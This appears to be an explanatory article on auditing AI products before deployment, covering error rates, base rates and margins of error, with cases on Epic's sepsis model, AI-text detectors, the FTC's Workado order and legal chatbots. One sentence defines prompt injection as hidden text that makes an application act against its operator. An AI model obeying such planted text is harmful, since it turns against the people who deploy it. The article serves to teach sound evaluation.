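# Auditing AI applications for bias and security flaws before deployment, and checking vendors' claims

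## What an audit of an AI application examines

An audit of an AI application examines a software product against stated criteria and ends in a written finding. Each product does a particular job, such as screening job applicants, matching faces, flagging benefit claims for a second look, estimating whether a machine wrote a text, or reviewing contracts. The company that sells or licenses the product is its vendor, and the organisation that uses it, such as an employer, hospital, council or police force, is its deployer. Vendors publish figures for how accurate, fair and secure their products are. A pre-deployment audit checks those figures, or produces better ones, before a wrong answer can deprive anyone of a job or a benefit payment.

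### The model and the application

A model is the trained component that takes an input and returns a score, a label or text. An application is what the deployer buys: one or more models together with their settings, their data sources and a screen that shows the result. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, as Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of 58 works on auditing whole systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose model becomes part of a "system" once a company builds it into a product. Most testing examines the model rather than the whole application. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

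Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how much remains unknown after a test of the model. Epic Systems, a US vendor of medical-records software, sells a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 at three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figure.

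But the AUROC only describes how well the scores rank patients, and a ward works with alerts, which the application issues when a score passes a threshold. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though every site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the AUROC doesn't show how many fewer. Even with a threshold fitted to each health system, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

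How alerts reach clinicians also matters. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the same product, untuned, on 31,951 hospitalisations in a three-hospital network around Boston. Scored hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.62. When they simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, a setting that hospitals choose themselves, the same model's AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms, common in patients who later developed sepsis, probably silenced the alerts nearer the event.

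Users can affect an application's performance more than any setting. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three language models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Those using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they would use at home, mostly an internet search. Some users left out symptoms, and some received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor trials in which another model played the patient predicted these results. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at drawing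 the missing details out of people, but it would take another trial with people to find out.

### Vendor, buyer and third party

ISO (2020), the international standards body, classifies testing by the tester's stake in the product. The vendor does first-party testing, a buyer or user does second-party testing, and someone who is independent of the vendor and has no interest as a user does third-party testing. A consultant who acts for the vendor and under its direction is still doing first-party testing.

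Vendors, buyers and third-party auditors each have a weakness when they test an application. The vendor knows the product best but has a sale at stake. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that the vendor's tests also tend to cover the uses it had in mind. The buyer has the local data that mattered so much in the sepsis case, but may be unable to see how the model works. A third-party auditor neither sells nor uses the application, but the vendor or buyer may pay its fee, and it needs someone else to give it access.

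Audit terms are less settled than ISO's definitions suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "third-party" only for auditors the audited company has not hired, such as regulators and journalists, and "external" for outsiders it has hired. A buyer who reads "independently audited" therefore still has to ask who paid for the audit.

### Tests, audits and certificates

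An audit compares test results with a criterion to judge whether a product passes. For example, if a test on old benefit claims shows that an application flags 10% of the correct ones, and the criterion sets a ceiling of 5%, the product fails. Under ISO's definition, the requirements are fixed before the audit begins. Otherwise, people can judge the same product by different criteria, as happened with COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica judged it by its false positive rates and called it biased against Black defendants, while its developer used another definition of fairness and called it fair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to argue that, without an agreed specification, audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions.

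*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for criteria concrete enough for an auditor to say unambiguously whether the product meets them. The auditor may either run the tests or check tests that the vendor ran. Lam and colleagues prefer checking, because an auditor who runs the tests must then judge its own work, but they concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. They all have ties to an audit firm, which gives them both experience of the subject and an interest in it. Opponents of compulsory audits object that there are too few standards to judge products against and that audits burden small firms most. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a US government text, records these objections but favours independent evaluation where the risk warrants it.

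A certificate is a statement that someone has shown that the criteria are met. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes this statement from testing, which "does not include an attestation". The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the vendor makes it and a certification if an independent body does. Either gives assurance only about what its criteria cover. In the primer's example, a safety standard for coffee pots that covers only the cord offers no assurance about the heating element.

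Companies advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It covers who is accountable, how staff assess risks, and what happens when something goes wrong. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a certifier's own sales page, says the certificate does not guarantee that AI systems are free from bias or error. The certificate attests that a management system was in place at the time of the audit. A hiring tool from a certified vendor may still reject one group of applicants far more often than another, and the certifier does not have to measure that difference before issuing a certificate.

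### Four outcomes and the rates drawn from them

Most of the applications named so far give a yes-or-no result, such as flag or pass, or match or no match. Suppose a council tests a product that flags benefit claims for investigation. It runs 1,000 old claims through the product, and caseworkers have already established that 50 of them were wrong and 950 correct. The threshold for flagging a claim is a score of 70 out of 100. All the numbers are invented.

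| | Claim was wrong | Claim was correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the product sorts correctly: (40 + 855) / 1,000 = 89.5%.
- The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong claims that it flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
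- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags: 95 / 950 = 10%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flags that fall on correct claims: 95 / 135 = 70%.

The last two measures divide the same 95 claims by different totals, so they are easy to confuse. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its product leaves nine in ten correct claims unflagged, even though seven in ten of the people it sends to the investigators have done nothing wrong. Accuracy is the least informative of the four measures when the thing sought is rare, since a product that never flagged anything would score 95% here.

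The false discovery rate also depends on how common wrong claims are. If *p* is their share of all claims, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − *p*) / [FPR × (1 − *p*) + TPR × *p*].

With *p* at 5%, the formula gives the 70% above. In a council where 20% of claims are wrong, the same product with the same two error rates would have a false discovery rate of 33%. The formula also fits the sepsis figures. In the Michigan study, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, and at the chosen threshold the application caught 60% of those and flagged 17% of the rest. That gives a false discovery rate of 87%, which matches the finding that 13% of flagged patients had sepsis.

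Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 50, for example, the product catches 46 of the 50 wrong claims but flags 190 correct ones. At 90, it flags only 19 correct claims but misses 25 wrong ones. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold, because it is highest at 90, at 95.6%, where the product misses half of the wrong claims the council bought it to find. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an older study of a different alert in an emergency department, gives a real example of this trade-off. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.04 raised the share of cases caught from 76.4% to 79.0%, and the median number of false alerts from 9.6 to 11.2 a day. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many alerts the staff can handle, and a deployer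 knows more about both than a vendor does.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that the product meets the criterion, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Under that presumption, requiring very strong evidence lets more bad products through, while requiring less fails more sound ones. The choice of presumption determines whether the vendor or whoever doubts the product must produce the evidence.

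### What makes a claim checkable

An audit can examine three kinds of vendor claim: that the product works, that it treats groups of people alike, and that it resists attack. The tester can use the table of outcomes without changes to check the first. To check the second, the tester makes a separate table for each group and compares the rates, or, for a hiring tool, computes the impact ratio. This is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. To check the third, the tester counts how many attacks succeed. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides text in material the application reads so that it will act against its operator's wishes.

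One invented advertisement for the council's product reads "95% accurate, bias-free fraud detection". Nobody could refute this, because it doesn't specify what the product got right, on whose claims or at what setting. A product that flags nothing might well meet that description. A second invented advertisement specifies a version, task, population, measure, threshold and comparison: "At a threshold of 70, version 3.2 flagged 80% of the housing claims that caseworkers found to be wrong and 10% of the correct ones, among all claims filed in one named city in 2025; the city's existing rules flagged 60% and 10%." If this is false, a tester with the same version and the same housing claims could show it.

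The sepsis studies show what goes wrong when an audit doesn't specify the version, task or population. On the same patients, Epic's original model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, against 0.82 to 0.92 for its successor, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Results also depend on how the task is defined. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan that removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the 60% caught there is 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total. Performance also varied by population, with the model ranking patients better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large academic centres.

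The choice of measure alone can change an audit's verdict. In the Boston data, the AUROC was 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. The number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. They argue that counting by stay makes the product look better than it is because it ignores false alarms that came well before a patient fell ill. The choice of measure also affects claims about groups. The AUROC was almost the same for patients under 34 (0.87) and patients aged 34 to 69 (0.86), and a vendor could call that equal treatment. But at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the application caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 59% in those aged 34 to 69.

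An audit that compares products should use a separate threshold for each one. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) advises evaluators to state each system's own operating point and never to re-score differently calibrated systems at one common threshold, because doing so can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. The comparison should also include what the deployer would do without the product. For a sepsis alert, that is the clinicians' own judgement, so Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90, which suggests that most of the alert's ability to rank patients did not come from picking up what the doctors already suspected.

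## How a vendor's accuracy figure is checked

A tester checks an accuracy figure by running the product on cases with known answers and counting the errors. The tester first defines exactly what claim is being tested, then draws cases from the buyer's own population, establishes the right answer for each case, runs the version being sold at the settings it is sold with, and reports the result with its margin of error. The test is called an external validation when the cases come from a place or population that the developer did not use.

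### The claim and the cases

Before the first run, the tester writes down the claim and what will count as an error. For example, some detectors of AI-written text return "mixed" as well as "AI" and "human". The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors in the versions available in June 2026 and counted "mixed" as a miss when AI had written the whole passage. Under that rule, the detector Pangram missed 10.1% on the hardest texts in the test, but the figure would have been 6.1% if "mixed" had counted as a catch. Either rule is defensible, but a tester who chooses after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the detector look better.

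The test cases should resemble those the buyer will use the product on. In the same test, the detector Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction as AI-written, but only 2 of 165 from human blogs. A fiction magazine that relied on the blog error rate would wrongly accuse about eight times as many authors as it expected.

The mix of easy and hard cases matters just as much. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group based in Boston. They trained it on the group's own patients from early 2023, then scored it on 198,494 adult visits between March and August 2024, with no overlap between the two sets. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.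 About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and fewer than 0.3% of those people had sepsis. The model can easily rank them below the sick, so including them raises the overall figure. A hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients can expect an AUROC nearer 0.75.

### Establishing the right answers

An error rate is only as reliable as the answers used to calculate it, and for many tasks experts disagree about those answers. No single test shows whether a patient had sepsis, so researchers decide afterwards by applying rules to the medical record. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three commonly used sets of rules, after checking their automatic labelling on a random sample of 35 records.

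| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three figures. A higher AUROC doesn't mean the alerts are more useful. At every threshold, a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, partly because more than twice as many patients qualify as cases under Sepsis-3. The buyer has to decide which definition matches what its staff will act on.

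Publication dates can help auditors check whether a text detector mistakes human writing for AI output. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a passage published some years earlier is almost certainly human. This method is simple and reliable, but it has two drawbacks. The detector may have been trained on old public text, which would make the test too easy. And if people's own writing has since become more like a chatbot's, old text will not show whether the detector mistakes current human writing for AI output.

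Testers of AI-text detectors have to generate the AI-written passages themselves, and the result depends on how hard they try to make those passages resemble human writing. Epoch AI showed three language models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Among the detectors, Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed roughly a quarter or more of the scientific writing. When the same models wrote on the same topics from a bare instruction such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", no detector missed more than 2 of the 297 passages. A vendor who tests only on plainly prompted text can therefore truthfully report a miss rate near zero.

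### Running the product as sold

Vendors can update an online product without notice, so a tester records the version and date. The tester also leaves the settings alone, or uses the ones the buyer will use. A tester who can adjust them has a lot of freedom, as Jabarian and Imas (2025) show in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They ran four AI-text detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching sets of AI passages. For each detector and genre, they first chose the threshold that best separated the human passages from the AI ones in that same material. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. Choosing thresholds this way gives every detector its best chance, as they say, but a buyer can't do it because it doesn't yet know which texts are AI-written.

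A tester can also compare AI-text detectors under a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate the buyer can accept. The tester adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under the cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses. In one comparison with a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text. A cap suits a school or publisher better than a general accuracy figure because it is based on how many false accusations the institution is willing to make.

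If staff can see the product's output during the test, they may change the outcomes its predictions are checked against. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case partly because a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help create the case it appears to have predicted. Dutta and colleagues avoided this with a silent test, run before the hospitals had decided whether to use the alerts. The software scored every patient every 15 minutes and stored the scores where no clinician could see them. A silent test gives the cleanest measurement of the predictions, but the buyer has to wait some months, and the test cannot show whether staff would respond well to the alerts.

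### The margin of error

In the Epoch AI test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. That does not make their false positive rate zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

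Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, nearly enough, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

With 495 clean cases, the bound is about 0.6%, or 6 false accusations per 1,000 human texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, includes a smaller check in which the same two detectors flagged none of 200 human texts. The paper calls this a "zero false positive rate", but 200 cases only show that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

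Supporting a claim of a very low error rate takes a very large test. Pieces Technologies claimed fewer than one error in 100,000 for its software that summarises hospital patients' notes. A vendor would need about 300,000 error-free cases to support that figure, and checking them by hand at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A single error would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, so the vendor would then need about 470,000 cases. A buyer with a few hundred cases can refute such a claim by finding several errors, but can't confirm it.

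The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Epoch AI's 495 passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to misjudge either all of an author's work or none of it, the test amounts to 99 trials and the bound rises to 3%. The effective number of trials is probably between 99 and 495.

When a test finds errors, the tester reports an interval around the observed rate. Originality.ai's 19 false positives in 495 give a rate of 3.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%. That interval lies well above zero, so the difference from the other two detectors is unlikely to be due to chance.

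### Why a true figure can still mislead

Suppose a detector really catches 98% of AI-written texts and passes 98% of human ones. An editor runs 10,000 submissions through it, 5% of them written by AI. The detector flags 490 of the 500 AI texts and 190 of the 9,500 human texts. About 28% of the 680 flagged texts were therefore written by humans.

| Share written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flagged texts that AI wrote |
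|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |

The vendor's figure of 98% accuracy is correct in every row. Only the base rate, the share of submissions that AI wrote, changes. Many vendors test on equal numbers of human and AI texts, as in the top row.

Some people who rely on AI detectors confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that get flagged, with the share of flagged texts that are human-written. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint, who runs a community for readers of romance novels, reports that Pangram advertises a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and concludes that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. That chance also depends on how many of the books AI wrote. If the advertised rate is right and the detector catches 98% of AI texts, about 1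 in 500 flagged books is human-written when AI wrote 5% of all the books, and about 1 in 11 when AI wrote only one book in 1,000.

A per-text figure also understates the risk to a person who submits several texts. If a detector has a false positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent, an applicant who writes five essays unaided has nearly a 10% chance of having at least one flagged.

### Workado's 98%

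Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text to marketers, students and other writers. From September 2023 to August 2024, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Workado claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

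The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave a different history in its *Complaint*. Students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and named it an academic detector. They also published results from tests on separate data, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On a mix of human-written and AI-written text of other kinds, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The FTC alleged that Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy and everyday prose that its customers submitted.

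The figure was therefore sound for the kind of text the students had measured it on. Workado applied it to other kinds of text, and the results that contradicted it were on the same public record. A buyer could have found the problem without running any tests by asking which texts the 98.3% referred to.

In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC described the 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint shows that 53.2% is the true positive rate, the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. That is the relevant number for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether a detector would notice it, and the coin comparison is fair in that case, but not for a teacher checking a mix of human and AI-written essays. If the students' 74.5% came from the same test and an even mix of texts, the model correctly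 identified about 96% of the human passages, whereas a coin would get half of them right. The announcement also credits the 53% to "independent testing", but the students, though independent of Workado, were testing their own model.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* became final on 21 August 2025. Under the order, Workado may make a claim about how well its detectors work only if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. The order defines such evidence as tests or other studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. These terms apply the general duty of substantiation to one company's products.

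Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement, report on its compliance a year after the order and annually for three more years, and keep records. The order runs for 20 years and requires no payment, but each violation of it could bring a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC's announcement of the proposed settlement.

A buyer could also use the order's list of records to question a vendor about a test. The records cover the test protocol and the reasons for its measures, the source of the test data, the number of cases of each kind, how the company kept training and test data apart, and why the data suit the product's expected uses. They also include intermediate results such as confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong outcomes like the one for the council's benefit claims. Workado's 98.3% figure would have failed the check on whether the test data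 suited the product's expected uses.

Outsiders may not see any of this. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (May 2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence on any web page that makes a claim. The order as issued has no such requirement, though its text still contains a cross-reference to one. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require third-party testing. The FTC declined, replying that evidence "can include independent testing" and that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. Workado may therefore still test its own product if the tests meet the order's standard.

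### A detector's figure that held

GPTZero, another commercial detector, did better when outsiders checked it on real applicants' essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) obtained 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, each with several essays, across the six admissions cycles from 2020 to 2025. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so applicants in the first three cycles had almost no chance to use it. Nearly any essay GPTZero flagged from those cycles would therefore be a false positive. It flagged virtually none, which the researchers found consistent with the company's stated error rate and with earlier independent audits.

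The design is worth copying by other buyers. The cases were written by the programme's own applicants in response to its own questions. Because the files were private, they are less likely than old reviews or novels to have been in a detector's training data. The researchers could also check whether the detectors wrongly flagged more writing by people who are not native English speakers, as earlier work had found. Neither international applicants nor those who had taken an English test had a higher false positive rate.

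Isley and colleagues could use old essays to check GPTZero's false positives, but not how much AI text it misses, because those essays contain none. For this reason, they think their count of AI use is probably too low. They also counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, so a programme that acted on lower-confidence labels would have to measure false positives again. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, though they got similar main results with Pangram.

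By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero flagged on these terms. The base-rate problem is small because AI use is so common and false positives are rare. Admissions staff who judged a sample of the essays by eye reached an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's labels, so the detector appears to be much more accurate than the staff.

Tests on other material support the low false positive rates of the leading commercial products. Jabarian and Imas found rates of 1% or less for Pangram in all six genres tested, and at most about 2.4% for GPTZero and Originality.ai. An older open-source detector, trained on the output of GPT-2, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, depending on the genre, even at thresholds chosen to suit it. Test results for one AI detector therefore don't show a buyer how accurate another is.

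### Epic's sepsis model, from 2021 to 2026

Epic's sepsis model has had the longest run of outside tests of any product discussed here. Epic's information sheet for the first version gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations (about 7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

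At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model issued alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but still missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

The gap came mainly from how each side determined which patients had sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on such data learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The first version even used antibiotic orders as an input. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US public health agency, and excluded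 scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

Epic disputed the result. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before launch. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the low one missed. It could not have changed the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The first version of the model used the same coefficients at every hospital, so the tuning Epic described was largely the choice of threshold.

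Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported the same 183 patients, who had sepsis and an alert but had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, and there was one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. This is the strongest part of Epic's reply, because the two sides agree on the count and differ over whether it justifies the extra work. A hospital with spare nurses might reasonably think it does.

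Tuttle and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that external tests of the first version outside Michigan produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters, which the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. External validation at one hospital can refute a claim that a product works everywhere, but it gives other hospitals only a rough idea of how well the product will work for them.

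Epic released the second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. In 2026, Wong and colleagues found Epic's figure for this version, 0.83 to 0.86, consistent with their own results. This confirmation comes partly from critics of the first version, since Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study that faulted it. They learned of Epic's figure in a February 2025 video call with two Epic employees. A buyer without such access might not have had a figure to check.

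The team included consecutive patients from the day each site switched over, for periods of two to about 17 months, and excluded any score that came after a patient met the definition of sepsis. The AUROCs at the four sites were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so one was just below Epic's range and two were above it. Warnings came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before sepsis, depending on the site.

Clinicians could see the alerts during the test, so the alerts could have influenced which patients received the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. The researchers give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version. They also acknowledge that their definition leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, who are the patients an alert should help most.

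The silent test in Boston avoids the first problem, and its overall AUROC of 0.89 on Sepsis-3 also supports Epic's claim. But when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before anyone had ordered a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Wong and colleagues had found a much smaller drop in a similar analysis. The vendor's headline figure has held up at five health systems, but it is less certain how much the model adds to the doctors' own suspicions.

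At the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the four sites would also have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

In 2023 and 2024, the two dominant US legal research companies began selling chatbots that answer lawyers' questions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said its product avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content of its Westlaw database. Both products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Neither company published evidence for its claim.

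*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford test of vendors' claims. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so they could not later drop the ones a product answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the chat window a lawyer would use and scored the answers by hand.

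The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer without citations, as incomplete. To check the scoring, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written rules and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time. The results therefore depend somewhat on the grader's judgement, but far too little for a claim of 100% to be true.

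| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points either side of 17% and about 6 either side of 33%. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general model that the researchers ran without a legal database for comparison. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI answered far fewer questions. Counting only answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for error.

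Many of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the cited case. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in a case about repaying fraudulent loans. Lexis+ AI presented an overruled case as good law and cited the decision that overruled it as support. When asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed, it cited a real opinion that someone else wrote.

The products often hallucinated on the general research questions that lawyers really ask, and they were most accurate on questions with false premises. The poor results therefore did not come only from the false-premise and trivia questions, which made up a quarter of the test and which a sceptic might call unfair. The dispute is mostly about what LexisNexis had promised. If "hallucination-free linked legal citations" means that every link opens a real document, the Stanford results do not refute it.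 Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool which linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would then pass too. A lawyer reading the advertisement would probably have taken it to mean that the citations support the answers, and on that reading the claim was false.

After the test, LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool and said that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. The promise still covers only the linked citations, but the company now says so more openly. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its Westlaw tool three times, then granted it after they had published results for its smaller product, Ask Practical Law AI. The Westlaw figures date from May 2024 and the rest from March and April, so both companies have had more than two years to improve their products since.

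Newer tests give a better picture of the technology, though not of those two companies. *VLAIR* (2025), published in October by the evaluation company Vals AI, put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of each overall score. All four AI products finished within four points of one another and ahead of the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi advertised its own accuracy result in a press release, 80% against 71% for the lawyers.

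Two hundred questions are too few to rank products with such close scores. But the result suggests that a buyer should try a general chatbot alongside any specialist tool before paying for the specialist one, although Alexi says its product was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. An accuracy of 80% is better than that of the lawyers in the control group, but still far below the promises made in 2023.

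The products in the test were also not a fair sample of the market. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. When vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published average will tend to overstate the field's performance. A missing product may have done badly or may never have entered. The Vals results contain no score for the current research tools of either LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so a law firm choosing between those two would have to test both with its own questions.

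## Hiring tools and the comparison of selection rates

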